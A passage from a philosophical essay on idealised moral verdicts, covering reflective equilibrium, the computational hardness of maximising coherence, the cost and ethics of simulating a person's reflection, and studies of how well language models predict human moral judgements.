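Real people have far more than seven beliefs, and they change what they mean by them. In Freivogel's trolley example, someone might object that *R* is too crude, and that their real objection is to killing a person as a means. We can add this as a fifth sentence, *M*: a person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone as a means. *M* implies *J* and *B* but is compatible with *W*, and *R* implies *M*.

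With the weights that previously led the person to give up *W*, they now adopt *M* and *W* together as their theory and still believe that the bystander may divert the trolley. They stop at a *Z* of 0.986, although two other states score 0.996. In one of these, the person believes that diverting the trolley is wrong, and in the other, they have no view about it. A single new distinction has therefore changed the verdict the process reaches, and the best states now differ on whether diverting the trolley is wrong. The proof that reflection always stops assumes a fixed, finite list of sentences, so it does not cover people who can keep drawing new distinctions.

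There is little evidence about how prolonged reflection changes people's moral judgements, since most experiments allow only seconds or minutes of thought. *Fickle Judgments in Moral Dilemmas* reports a study in which 119 people judged dilemmas intuitively, after deliberating and after a group discussion. The paper describes their culture as interdependent, meaning that it emphasises people's ties to one another. The proportion of utilitarian judgements fell from 52.9% for intuition to 43.7% after deliberation and 37.0% after discussion. Deliberation and discussion evidently changed some answers, but in the opposite direction to what Greene's theory predicts. In the studies that Rehren combined, the average effect of deliberation was close to zero. If reflection drew people towards one answer to these dilemmas, we might expect it to move them in a more consistent direction. The retests by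 Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong and the order effects among professional philosophers suggest that reflection doesn't reliably make judgements stable either.

Knight's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers a reply on behalf of wide reflective equilibrium, which is that psychology is among the theories people should consider, so they can learn about order effects and compensate for them. This helps only up to a point, because a philosopher who knows that the order of the cases affects her verdict on the switch case still doesn't know which verdict to correct.

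### If several verdicts remain

The doctor in the earlier example would settle on Alice if she considered need first and on Bill if she considered the queue first. If neither path involves a mistake, one response is that her idealised verdict is indeterminate, so there is no fact about whom she would choose on careful reflection. This avoids an arbitrary choice, but it leaves her without guidance. It also seems too strong if nearly every path leads to Alice and only a few unusual ones lead to Bill.

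Another response is to make the verdict relative to the path of reflection. Freivogel similarly proposes that philosophers report an equilibrium together with the initial commitments, logical relations and weights that produced it. It can then be true both that the doctor would favour Alice if she considered need first and that she would favour Bill if she considered the queue first. The drawback is that anyone who controls the order of the doctor's reading can control her idealised verdict.

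The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests comparing the two paths step by step to see whether one includes a worse decision. If neither does, he would accept that both results are equally justified, which he regards as pluralism rather than relativism. The comparison is worth making because it is further reflection and may expose a mistake, but it would not help a person who had to choose between two equally good paradigms.

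A more cautious response is to accept only the conclusions that all the paths share. In the trolley example, all three weightings led to the conclusions that the judge must not have an innocent person executed and that the bystander must not push the man. Their results differed only on the switch. The person could treat the two shared conclusions as idealised verdicts and suspend judgement about the switch. This seems the best response for someone who wants to know what they can rely on, because it doesn't require them to pick a favourite path.

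This approach works only if we limit which paths count. If we included every possible starting point, no sentence would survive in Freivogel's simulations, because each was negated in some other equilibrium. We therefore need to decide which starting points and steps belong to the doctor's own reflection and which would amount to replacing her with someone else.

The paths may also lead to the same verdict for different reasons. With one set of weights, the person condemns the push because *R* forbids all such killings. With the other weights, they treat the wrongness of pushing as a separate principle with no further justification. The person can be confident that pushing the man is wrong, but they have no principle common to all the paths to apply to new cases.

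## What would it take to compute an idealised verdict?

Once we have decided which facts the doctor should learn and which ways of reflecting count as her own, we still have to find out where that reflection leads. If her idealised verdict is the one that belongs to her most coherent set of beliefs, we can search for that set without asking how she would arrive at it. We could also simulate her by building a model of her mind, giving it the facts and plenty of time, and seeing what verdict results. Searching and simulating can give different answers, and they take a lot of computation for different reasons.

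### Finding an answer and checking one

Computer scientists measure how hard a problem is by how quickly the number of steps needed to solve it grows with its size. A yes-or-no problem belongs to the class P if some method always solves it in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of its size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. It belongs to NP if a computer can check the evidence for a "yes" answer that quickly, however long it takes to find the evidence.

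Suppose we want to know whether the doctor can accept some of her 100 beliefs and reject the rest in a way that scores at least 500 for coherence. We can check a proposed pattern by adding up the constraints it satisfies, and 100 beliefs have only 4,950 pairs. Finding such a pattern could take far longer. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates this difference with a salad bar that has 30 ingredients, where the taste of a salad depends on how they combine. Someone who imagined one salad a second would need about 34 years to consider them all, and each additional ingredient would double the time.

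A problem is NP-hard if an efficient solution to it would give us an efficient solution to every problem in NP. If P and NP differ, no efficient method solves every case of an NP-hard problem. As of late November 2026, nobody had proved that they differ, but most computer scientists believe they do, according to an RMF24 article from that time, *AI i P kontra NP. Stawką bezpieczeństwo szyfrowania na świecie*.

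### Why maximising coherence is hard

Thagard and Verbeurgt proved that maximising coherence is NP-hard by showing that anyone who could do it efficiently could also efficiently solve MAX CUT. In MAX CUT, lines join some of the points in a network, and the task is to divide the points into two groups so that as many lines as possible run from one group to the other.

To turn this into a coherence problem, we replace each point with a belief and each line with a negative constraint of weight 1. If we accept one group of beliefs and reject the other, a negative constraint is satisfied exactly when its two beliefs are in different groups. The coherence score *W* therefore equals the number of lines that run between the two groups. With three points all joined to each other, for example, at most two of the three lines can do so, which means a person with three mutually incompatible beliefs can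 satisfy at most two of the three constraints. An efficient method for maximising coherence would also solve every MAX CUT problem efficiently, so maximising coherence is NP-hard because MAX CUT is.

Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns for 100 beliefs would take a computer 40 million years at 10¹⁵ patterns a second, and ten more beliefs would raise that to about 40 billion.

Thagard and Verbeurgt compare this exhaustive search with four quicker methods:

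| Method | How it works | Guaranteed share of the highest *W* |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive | Tries every pattern | 100% |
| Incremental | Accepts or rejects each belief in turn and never goes back | About 50% on average for a similar method on MAX CUT |
| Connectionist | Lets activation spread through a network until it settles | None |
| Greedy | Starts at random and keeps making the single switch that helps most | None given |
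| Semidefinite programming | Solves an easier version of the problem and rounds the answer | 87.8% |

Semidefinite programming makes the problem easier by giving each belief one of many directions instead of accepting or rejecting it. A computer can solve this version efficiently and then convert each direction back into acceptance or rejection. The conversion loses some coherence, but the average loss is limited.

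The result of the incremental method depends heavily on the order in which someone considers the beliefs. In the earlier footbridge network with *x* at 1, suppose someone has already accepted both "do not kill" and "save the most lives". If they consider pushing next, they accept it because it fits with saving the most lives, and then reject refraining because it is incompatible with pushing. If they consider refraining first, they accept it and reject pushing. The first order gives a score of 10.5 and the second 11.5, so only the second leads to the best pattern. Thagard and Verbeurgt still think that the incremental method may be roughly how people with limited attention and memory often reason.

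The connectionist method is not guaranteed to settle, but it has worked well in practice. Thagard's networks for explanations in science and law, some with more than 150 propositions, always settled in fewer than 200 cycles. A larger program for finding analogies, with over 400 units and 10,000 links, did too. When it searched 25 of Shakespeare's plays for the one most like *West Side Story*, it found *Romeo and Juliet*.

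If P and NP differ, no efficient method for coherence problems can have a better guarantee than 87.8%. In October 2026 OpenAI published a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture generated by an AI model. *New series of proofs toward proving the Unique Games Conjecture* (2018) explains that the conjecture identifies the best efficient method for a large family of problems about satisfying as many constraints as possible, such as the seating preferences of wedding guests. In *Podcast about the Topic*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who reports that the release also contains a direct proof of the best possible guarantee for MAX CUT. The same limit applies to coherence because every MAX CUT problem is also a coherence problem.

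Thagard and Verbeurgt presumed that the time needed for an exact solution must grow exponentially, but NP-hardness alone does not imply this. OpenAI and Anthropic have since disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerned a closely related problem called 3-SAT, as The News International's *AI models challenge one of Computer Science's biggest assumptions* reports. According to Aaronson, OpenAI's method solves 3-SAT in roughly exp(*n*/√log *n*) steps for *n* variables. This improvement makes little practical difference, because with a million variables the exponent is still about 270,000.

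### Hard problems in other moral theories

The doctor's idealised verdict might depend on something other than coherence, such as which act has the best consequences. Stenseke examines problems from three kinds of moral theory and finds that most are intractable, meaning the time needed to solve them grows too fast with their size. Some are undecidable, so no method can solve every case.

Consequentialists have to evaluate whole plans, of which there are very many, because the effects of several acts together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. They also have to work out what probably causes what, which is hard, especially in a changing world that the agent can only partly observe. Deontologists can check whether an act is a push without forecasting anything, but a rule against doing anything that leads to a death requires much the same forecasts as consequentialism. Working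 out whether a set of general rules permits an act can also be intractable or undecidable, depending on how expressive the rules are. Virtue ethics, which concerns good character, avoids some of these calculations by having the agent learn from experience, but the learning is also difficult. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million kinds of case, and no one could learn a separate response to each.

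Stenseke concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is reasonable if "perfect" means giving the best answer to every problem that could arise under a theory, and it applies equally to any human whose thinking is a form of computation. Railton's fully informed adviser, A+, is perfectly skilled at choosing means to ends, but no physical adviser could have that skill in general if choosing the best plan is intractable. Railton can reply that A+ is only a way of describing which facts matter. A best plan exists even if nobody could find it, as does the most coherent pattern in a huge network of beliefs.

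### What the worst case leaves open

NP-hardness applies to methods that must work on every possible input. The doctor needs an answer to only one question, and her beliefs may be much easier to deal with than the worst case.

Her problem may be small. If only 30 beliefs bear on who should get the medicine, there are about a billion ways to accept or reject them, and an ordinary computer can try them all. Horne and colleagues suggest that people consider only a few of their moral beliefs at a time. If they are right, problems this small are common in everyday judgement. Idealised verdicts may still involve larger problems, because careful reflection is supposed to bring in beliefs that people normally overlook.

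A large problem can also have a structure that makes it easier to solve. If all the doctor's constraints can be satisfied together, finding a pattern that does so is easy, because accepting one belief determines which connected beliefs she should accept or reject. The difficulty comes from constraints that conflict. Suppose she has a million beliefs, but every negative constraint involves at least one of ten contested ones. We can try all 1,024 ways of accepting or rejecting those ten. For each, an efficient method can find the best pattern for the other beliefs exactly, because they have only positive constraints among themselves. Computer scientists call the study of such cases parameterised complexity. Nobody has mapped a real person's moral beliefs well enough to say whether they have a structure like this.

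Nearly optimal answers are harder to rely on because they can give the opposite verdict, as in the footbridge example. But semidefinite programming also gives an upper limit on *W*, which is sometimes enough to identify the most coherent verdict. Suppose we find a pattern in which Alice gets the medicine and *W* is 940, and the upper limit for patterns in which anyone else gets it is 930. The most coherent verdict must then favour Alice, even if we never find the best pattern. This works only when the verdicts differ enough in *W*, so it will tend to leave unresolved the cases that people find difficult.

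van Rooij and Wright, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, object to using approximate methods to explain how people think. If people cannot maximise coherence in every case, then either they don't really maximise it, or the problems they face have some special property that makes this possible. Thagard and Verbeurgt offer approximate methods instead of choosing between these explanations. But an approximate method sometimes gives a different answer from the one that maximises coherence, and in those cases it cannot be true both that people use the method and that they maximise coherence.

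This objection seems correct about the strict theory. A defender could still make the weaker claim that people usually come close, which experiments could test. The objection also means we have to choose what counts as an idealised verdict. We could treat maximum coherence as the standard and count any shortfall as a mistake, or we could ask what a person would conclude by their own methods with more time. For the person in the footbridge example who changed one belief at a time, a search for maximum coherence would return a verdict that their own reflection would not reach.

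### Breadth, depth and regret

People who can't consider everything have to decide what to leave out. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) offers a framework for measuring what they lose by doing so. It represents a moral situation as a network. The points are people or other things that matter morally, and the lines show who directly affects whom. An agent usually works with a simplified network, which may lump several people together.

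Breadth is the number of points plus the number of lines in the simplified network. If the doctor represents herself and her three patients, with a line between her and each patient, the breadth is 4 + 3 = 7. Depth is the number of steps ahead for which she works out the consequences. In the basic model, a breadth of *b* and a depth of *H* cost:

cost = *αb* + *βbHᵖ*

The first term is the computation needed to represent the situation, and the second is the computation needed to follow its consequences. *α* and *β* are positive constants, and *p* is at least 1. If representation takes almost no computation, doubling the breadth halves the depth the doctor can reach with the same total computation when *p* is 1, and reduces it by about 29% when *p* is 2. The model leaves out the computation needed to compare different plans, which can grow exponentially.

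Regret is the difference between the value of the best possible course of action and the value of the one the agent chooses. Kanwal and colleagues give an example about political polarisation. A moderator can sanction two extremists, or sanction them along with a third person who connects them to moderates. Sanctions create resentment, which takes time to spread. Higher values are better:

| Depth | Sanction the extremists only | Sanction the connector too |
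|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 steps | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions all three people, which gives a regret of about 0.32. Looking ten steps ahead would avoid this mistake. Too little breadth can cause the same mistake, because a moderator who treats the three as a single group cannot sanction only two of them.

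Kanwal and colleagues suggest that moral theories are strategies for different conditions. Utilitarians consider many people to a moderate depth, while contractualists, who ask whether each person could reasonably object, consider a few people in great depth. The researchers represent virtue ethics as a policy learned in advance that looks no steps ahead, so it resembles a model-free system. People with the same values could therefore disagree because they divided their effort differently.

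The suggestion helps explain disagreements over forecasts, but it is not neutral between moral theories. The framework defines an action's true value as the sum of the welfare that follows from it, with later welfare counting for less. By this definition, a rule against killing can only be a useful shortcut. A deontologist like Quinn, who thinks killing a person as a means wrongs that person, would not accept that unlimited computing power could make the rule unnecessary.

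Regret also assumes a single scale of value, which a divided mind like the doctor's may lack.

### Does the halting problem rule out moral computation?

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If a program that could do this existed, we could write a second program that runs this checker on itself. The second program would run forever if the checker predicted that it would stop, and stop if the checker predicted that it wouldn't, so the checker would be wrong about it.

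In *Why Machines Can't Be Moral*, Passamonti (2024) argues that a machine that learns its principles from examples can't be a moral agent, because no checker can guarantee that it will finish deliberating. In the paper's example, a military drone is about to strike an airbase when civilians gather nearby. The drone has to reconsider whether a strike fits its commitments to destroying targets, limiting other damage and obeying international law. If it never finishes, it may carry on with the strike without having decided to. Passamonti says a human operator would always reach a decision.

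The argument proves too little. Turing showed that no single checker can tell, for every program, whether it will stop, but many programs provably do, including Beisbart and colleagues' model of reflection. Passamonti accepts that some of the drone's decisions may be computable but thinks that nobody can know in advance which ones, because its learned principles are inscrutable. Engineers could still have the drone abort the strike if it hasn't decided within a time limit, and nobody would need to understand those principles for this to work. Passamonti also gives no reason to think that people always reach a decision. If human thought is a kind of computation, the halting problem raises the same question about them.

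The halting problem applies better to idealised verdicts with no time limit. Suppose we define the doctor's idealised verdict as the one she would reach after a hundred years of reflection. If a computer can simulate her, it can in principle find this verdict by simulating those hundred years. But suppose we define it as the verdict she would eventually reach and never revise. Running the simulation would not be enough, because however long she had favoured Alice, she might still change her mind. For a reasoner with unlimited memory, no general method can determine whether this will happen. A physical brain has only finitely many distinguishable states, so the theorem does not strictly apply to it, but the number is so vast that this is little practical help. Setting a time limit therefore makes the idealised verdict much easier to compute, although any particular limit may seem arbitrary.

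### The cost of simulating reflection

In a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith estimated how much computing power it would take to match the human brain. Estimates based on the brain's known mechanisms mostly fell between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second. He thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and put the chance of needing more than 10²¹ at less than 10%.

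A century is about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations a second, simulating a century of the doctor's reflection would take about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. This is far fewer than the 1.27 × 10³⁰ patterns that an exhaustive search of 100 beliefs would have to check. The simulation takes fewer operations because the doctor would never consider most of those patterns, and for the same reason it might not find the most coherent one.

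A single run would be enough only if her reflection always ended in the same place. If noise or path dependence can change the result, we need many runs to estimate how often she would favour Alice. Suppose that she would do so in 55% of runs. With *n* independent runs and a true share near one half, the standard error of the observed share is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ *n*) = 0.5 ÷ √*n*

For the difference between 55% and 50% to equal two standard errors, each standard error must be 0.025, so *n* must be 400. The total cost is then about 10²⁷ operations:

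| Operations per second | One century | 400 runs of a century |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 3 × 10²² | 10²⁵ |
| 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁷ |
| 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10²⁹ |
| 10²¹ | 3 × 10³⁰ | 10³³ |

Even with 400 runs, we would detect the difference only about half the time, because the observed share will often fall below 55% by chance. We would need about 800 runs to detect it four times out of five. If the true share were 51%, the same two-standard-error calculation would give 10,000 runs. A clear majority would take far fewer runs to detect, and would also be a better reason to call the result the doctor's idealised verdict.

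### What the estimate leaves out

Carlsmith was estimating what it would take to perform tasks as well as a human brain, not to reproduce a particular person. A system could be an excellent doctor and still give different verdicts from this doctor. To simulate her, we would need a faithful model of her brain, including the connections that store her memories and values and the chemical processes that affect her moods. Nobody can make such a model, and faster computers would not give us the measurements we lack.

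It would also be hard to tell whether a model was faithful enough. We could give the doctor and the model the same cases and compare their answers, but even the real doctor might reverse some of her verdicts on hard cases from one week to the next. A model that matched her on a thousand quick judgements could still diverge from her over decades of reflection. If small errors grow during moral thought, the simulated doctor might settle on Bill where the real one would have settled on Alice. Running the model 400 times would not correct an error that every run shared.

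Somebody would also have to supply the doctor with accurate information about the patients, along with books, arguments and perhaps people to talk to. If she discussed the case with ten colleagues whose brains we simulated in equal detail, the simulation would take eleven times as much computation. No human brain has had to reflect on one question for a century, and she might become bored, lonely or forgetful, or develop dementia. Preventing these things would mean changing her, and each change would be part of the idealisation procedure, just as full information is.

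Finally, the 400 runs have to differ in some way. We could vary the order in which she meets the arguments, her mood at the start, or the random noise in her brain. However much computing power we have, we must still decide how often each variation should occur, because the result depends on it. Alice might win 55% of the time if half the runs began with an argument about need, but 70% if nine in ten did.

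### Would the simulated doctor be a person?

A faithful simulation of the doctor would remember her childhood and say that it was conscious. If it were conscious, 400 runs of a century each would create 40,000 years of experience to allocate one dose of medicine. Ending each run might amount to killing someone. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom called harming conscious beings inside a computer "mind crime".

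Functionalists think that having a mind depends on how a system's parts work together, not on what they are made of. On this view, a sufficiently faithful simulation of the doctor would be conscious if she is. John Searle objected in 1980 that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. Functionalists reply that thinking is more like arithmetic than like rain, since a computer that simulates adding two numbers does add them. Philosophers have not settled this dispute, but even if there were only a 1% chance that the simulations were conscious, the expected amount of experience would be 400 years, which is a lot to risk over a single dose.

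The doctor could agree to the experiment beforehand, and each simulated doctor would remember having agreed. But a simulated doctor might change her mind after a year, and the original doctor's consent would be a poor reason to keep her there. The researchers could give the simulated doctors pleasant surroundings, let them stop when they wished, and save them instead of deleting them. These precautions would make the experiment more humane, but a century of reflection would be harder to guarantee.

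They would also have to decide what to tell her. If she knew she was one of 400 copies created to settle a question about medicine, she might think about little else, and her verdict might reflect fear or resentment. If they hid this, she would lack an important fact about her situation, although full information was one of the reasons for running the simulation.

A search through a network of 100 beliefs raises no comparable worry, because nobody has good reason to think that such a network feels anything. Many models fall between that network and a full simulation of the brain, and it is unclear where in this range a person might begin to exist. Yudkowsky suggested in a 2008 essay, *Nonperson Predicates*, looking for a test that would identify some computations as definitely not people and give no answer about the rest. Such a test could be useful without a complete theory of consciousness,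 as long as it never classified a person as not a person. But the more of the doctor's mind a model reproduced to get her verdict right, the less likely it would be to pass.

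## Can idealised verdicts be predicted without running the whole process?

The number 7¹⁰⁰⁰ has 846 digits, but we can tell that the last one is 1 without working out the rest. The last digits of the powers of 7 repeat in the order 7, 9, 3, 1, and 1,000 is a multiple of four. If the doctor's reflection has similar regularities, a predictor might find out where a century of it would lead without simulating the century.

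Predictors have to learn from examples, though. Researchers can collect as many actual verdicts as they can pay for, but they can't collect any idealised ones, so most work so far predicts the verdicts people give now.

### Learning one person's weights

An early attempt to predict individual people's verdicts used the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars. In each of a session's 13 scenarios, a car's brakes have failed, and the visitor chooses whether it should stay on course or swerve, which determines who dies. Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, described each outcome by 18 features, such as how many of the characters saved are young, female or doctors. Their model gives each visitor a weight for each feature. It calculates an outcome's value by multiplying each weight by the number of characters saved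 with that feature, then adding the results. The softmax formula, with *β* at 1, turns the difference between the two outcomes' values into a probability of swerving.

Suppose, with invented weights, that someone gives 1 point for each person saved, adds 0.8 for a child and subtracts 0.3 for an elderly person. Swerving would save one child, worth 1.8, and staying would save two elderly people, worth 1.4. The probability of swerving is then 0.60.

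A few answers are not enough to estimate 18 weights, so the model also uses other people's answers. It assumes that each person's weights vary around the average for a group, such as a country, and estimates the group and the individuals together. Suppose the group's average weight on youth is 1, with a variance of 0.25 between people, and one person's own answers suggest a weight of 2, with an error variance of 0.75. The group average counts for more because its variance is smaller, so the combined estimate is 1.25. The model also estimates how the weights are correlated. If people who put a high value on infants usually put a high value on pregnant women too, an answer about an infant is evidence about both weights.

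Kim and colleagues gave the model eight answers from each of up to 128 people and had it predict each person's other five. Its accuracy improved as they added people. It predicted better than models that gave everyone the same weights and one that treated each person in isolation, so using both the group's answers and the differences between individuals improved the predictions. In a separate sample of 1,727 Americans, people took longer over choices for which the model's predictions were less certain.

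But a sum of fixed weights is a restrictive way to model a mind. Flanigan and Si prove that models of this general type correspond to a special case, in which each choice can be assessed separately on every priority and indecision is only noise. The modeller must also list the relevant features beforehand, which is difficult when a rule has many exceptions.

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, studied the rule against jumping a queue. At a deli, a customer who just wants tap water can usually go to the front, but one who wants a soda can't, even if both would take equally long to serve. The 301 participants judged cases like these and estimated the delay, the benefit to the person pushing in, and what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. The researchers' model links the details of a case to these estimates, and the estimates to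 a verdict. They argue that a system trained only on examples will go wrong when an exception is very different from its training examples. A model that includes people's reasons has a better chance, because the same reasons can apply to an unfamiliar case.

### Language models as predictors

A language model is a program that learns to continue text from an enormous number of examples, so nobody has to give it a list of morally relevant features. Some are trained specifically on moral judgements. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one, Delphi, which learned from 1.75 million judgements, mostly by educated Americans. General-purpose models also do well on familiar cases. In 2023 Dillion and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings.

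Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether this agreement would survive small changes in wording that made a large difference to the meaning. They took 30 of the scenarios, wrote a second version of each, and had 374 Americans rate one version or the other from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). These are three of the results:

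| Scenario | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | −2.94 | −3.90 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shave him | 0.48 | −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |
| Trying to find the owner of an expensive briefcase | 3.36 | 3.64 |
| Trying to find the key of an expensive briefcase | −0.47 | 3.74 |

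The ratings of four models correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wordings, but at 0.46 to 0.64 on the new ones. The developers of one of the four, CENTAUR, had trained it to simulate human behaviour, using about 10 million responses from 160 psychology experiments. Its correlation fell from 0.99 to 0.61.

Perhaps the models treated "shave" as a misprint for "shame", although their instructions stated that surprising words were not errors. Some of the new scenarios were also very odd, such as closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito. All four models are now old, so newer ones may do much better on these items. The experiment is still a good reason to test predictors on new scenarios, since a researcher who used only the original ones would have found almost perfect agreement.

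Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, changed the situation itself in dilemmas about breaking a moral rule. They made the benefits explicit, described the suffering vividly, or replaced a stranger with someone close, such as a family member. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break the rule, as did people. But the explicit benefits had the largest effect on most models, whereas the close relationship had the largest effect on people, making them about 12 percentage points more likely to favour breaking the rule. A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas was also a poor guide to whether the changes would affect it as they affected people. GPT-4o-mini matched people's leanings on 65% of the originals, but the correlations between its shifts and theirs were only 0.28 to 0.50. These correlations are very imprecise because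 the comparison with people used only 20 dilemmas and 132 participants.

A model can also reach human-like verdicts in a different way from people. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) compared people with five models on cases about whistleblowers. The models broadly reproduced people's moral judgements but portrayed the whistleblowers as kinder and less hostile than people did.

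These failures are especially serious for idealised verdicts, because giving the doctor all the facts changes the context. A predictor that matches her present verdicts but wrongly predicts how new information would change them will fail in the cases where her idealised verdict differs from her actual one.

Running a model several times on the same scenario can give some warning of errors in its predictions. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 reached the same verdict in three runs on 96.1% of scenarios and a DeepSeek model on 86.6%. When a model's verdicts on a scenario varied between runs, its verdict was also more likely to change when researchers altered the text, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.49. This variation is a weak signal, but it could help researchers decide which predictions to check with people.

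### The noise ceiling

The noise ceiling is the highest accuracy that any predictor could reach, given how much a person's own answers vary. Suppose someone who judges each case twice gives the same answer 80% of the time. The ceiling depends on how the variation is spread across cases:

| Pattern of answers | How often two answers agree | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Every case gets its usual answer 89% of the time | 80% | 89% |
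| 60% of cases always get the same answer and 40% are coin tosses | 80% | 80% |

In both rows, a predictor does best by naming the usual answer every time. Other patterns give ceilings between these two. In the retests of sacrificial dilemmas, where 14% of answers reversed, the ceiling is between 86% and 92% by the same reasoning. A predictor that also measured mood and context might do better.

An accuracy of 85% could therefore be nearly perfect for a set of hard cases and poor for a set of easy ones. Researchers can also raise the score by leaving out hard cases. *Beyond Human Judgment* (2025) criticises an earlier comparison, which found language models superior to people, for using a strict majority vote that kept only the less ambiguous material. Its own method estimates how much the human judges disagree.

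The correlations of 0.97 and above in Schröder and colleagues' study are for the average ratings of large groups, in which individual variation mostly cancels out, so they do not show that a model could predict what any one participant would say.

Accuracy also fails to penalise overconfidence. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, large models often have almost fixed preferences on Moral Machine dilemmas that divide people more evenly. Suppose a person would spare the pedestrians 70% of the time. Predictors that give this a probability of 0.70 and 0.99 will both be right 70% of the time. But the average squared gap between prediction and outcome is 0.21 for the first predictor and 0.29 for the overconfident one.

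The ceiling applies to predictions of single actual verdicts, and idealised verdicts may vary less. If the doctor favours Alice 80% of the time, a predictor that always names Alice will be wrong about one actual verdict in five. It could still be right every time about what the doctor would conclude on reflection, or wrong every time if her usual choice is a mistake.

### Values or mistakes?

Suppose a predictor could tell us what the doctor would do in every possible situation. To work out her idealised verdicts from this, we might try to separate what she values from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it, and then remove the mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that her choices alone do not allow this. Suppose she always treats the sickest patient. Two explanations fit equally well:

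- She wants the sickest patient to live, and she always does what best achieves her aims.
- She wants the sickest patient to die, and she always does what worst achieves her aims.

Without her mistakes, the doctor in the first line would keep treating the sickest patient, while the doctor in the second would let that patient die. More observations will not show which explanation is right, because the explanations predict the same choice in every situation. Any values are compatible with her behaviour if we assume a suitable pattern of mistakes.

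The second explanation is about as complex as the first by Armstrong and Mindermann's measure, which is the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. Reversing both the doctor's aims and her way of pursuing them adds only a little to the program, so the second explanation can't be dismissed as too complicated. Other bad explanations are simpler still, such as that she values doing exactly what she does and never makes a mistake. A sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each kind of choice, though this part of the argument is informal.

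We therefore need assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as reasoning well, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. A common one is that people are noisily rational, meaning they choose an option more often the more they value it. Kim and colleagues' model makes this assumption. It rules out the murderous doctor, but under it, every regular tendency counts as a value. If someone consistently refuses to push the man off the footbridge, the refusal counts as something they value, even if they themselves would call it a mistake.

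Researchers can instead assume particular biases, such as giving too little weight to the future, and estimate these along with the person's values. This works only for tendencies that someone has already classified as biases. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposes that human values have a rational structure, so we can infer some values from other values as well as from behaviour. For example, if we know that the doctor cares about her patients' health, we can infer that she would care about a new treatment that improves it.

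Evidence about how a person reaches a decision could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet. She may want to win the money and have calculated from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have judged from his confident manner that he has the better hand. Her choice is the same either way, but if we could see whether she was calculating from the cards or reading his behaviour, we could tell what she wanted. Models of moral subsystems might provide this kind of evidence if we could tell what each process in the brain represents.

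The theorem is less of an obstacle if we define an idealised verdict as what the doctor would say after a specified kind of reflection. If we knew how she would behave in every possible situation, we would know what she would say after ten years of careful thought, without having to separate her values from her mistakes. But we would also know what she would say after ten years of brainwashing. We could not tell from her behaviour which of the two answers to use, so the normative assumption becomes part of the idealisation procedure.

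### Models with some idealisation

In *Computational ethics* (2022), Awad, Levine and colleagues propose a research programme, inspired by Marr's work on vision, that combines predictive models with reflective equilibrium. Researchers would state moral principles precisely enough for a computer to apply them, measure the moral intuitions of experts and the public, and compare the two on a growing set of test cases. When a principle and an intuition conflicted, they would revise one of them and test again. For example, a rule that gives kidneys to the healthiest patients may seem reasonable until tests show that it disadvantages poor people, who tend to have more illnesses.

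They also suggest designing some systems to follow what the public would believe without ignorance, confusion, excessive emotion or bias. For kidney allocation, researchers would first ask people which features of patients should matter, such as urgency, and which should not, such as race. They would then model how much weight people give each relevant feature by having them choose between two patients at a time. Finally, they would adjust the model using experiments on what unbiased people choose.

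We can try a simple version on the doctor with one dose of medicine. Alice had the highest total when we added the doctor's original scores for care, fairness and loyalty. If the doctor says that loyalty to friends and family should not affect medical decisions, we can remove the loyalty scores, which leaves Alice with 11, Bill with 12 and Carl with 6. The model now predicts that her idealised verdict favours Bill.

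This is easy to do and to inspect, but it depends on everything else staying the same. A doctor who stopped favouring her friends might also come to care more about need, and a small increase in that weight would put Alice ahead again. Some corrections are easier to test. Awad and colleagues point out that most people don't know how painful and inconvenient dialysis is. Researchers could tell a random half of the participants about it and measure how the weights change.

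### Stand-ins for the missing data

Nobody can collect idealised verdicts, but researchers could train models on verdicts that come closer to them. They could pay people to study a case for a week, with access to experts and opposing arguments, and train a model to predict their final verdicts from their first ones. They would then test the model on new people and new cases. They could also ask some participants to continue for a year. If a model trained on a week's reflection predicted verdicts after a year, we would have some reason to trust its predictions for longer periods of reflection, unless people were still changing their minds as often in the twelfth month as in the first. Giving people the same arguments in different orders would show how much of the change depended on the order.

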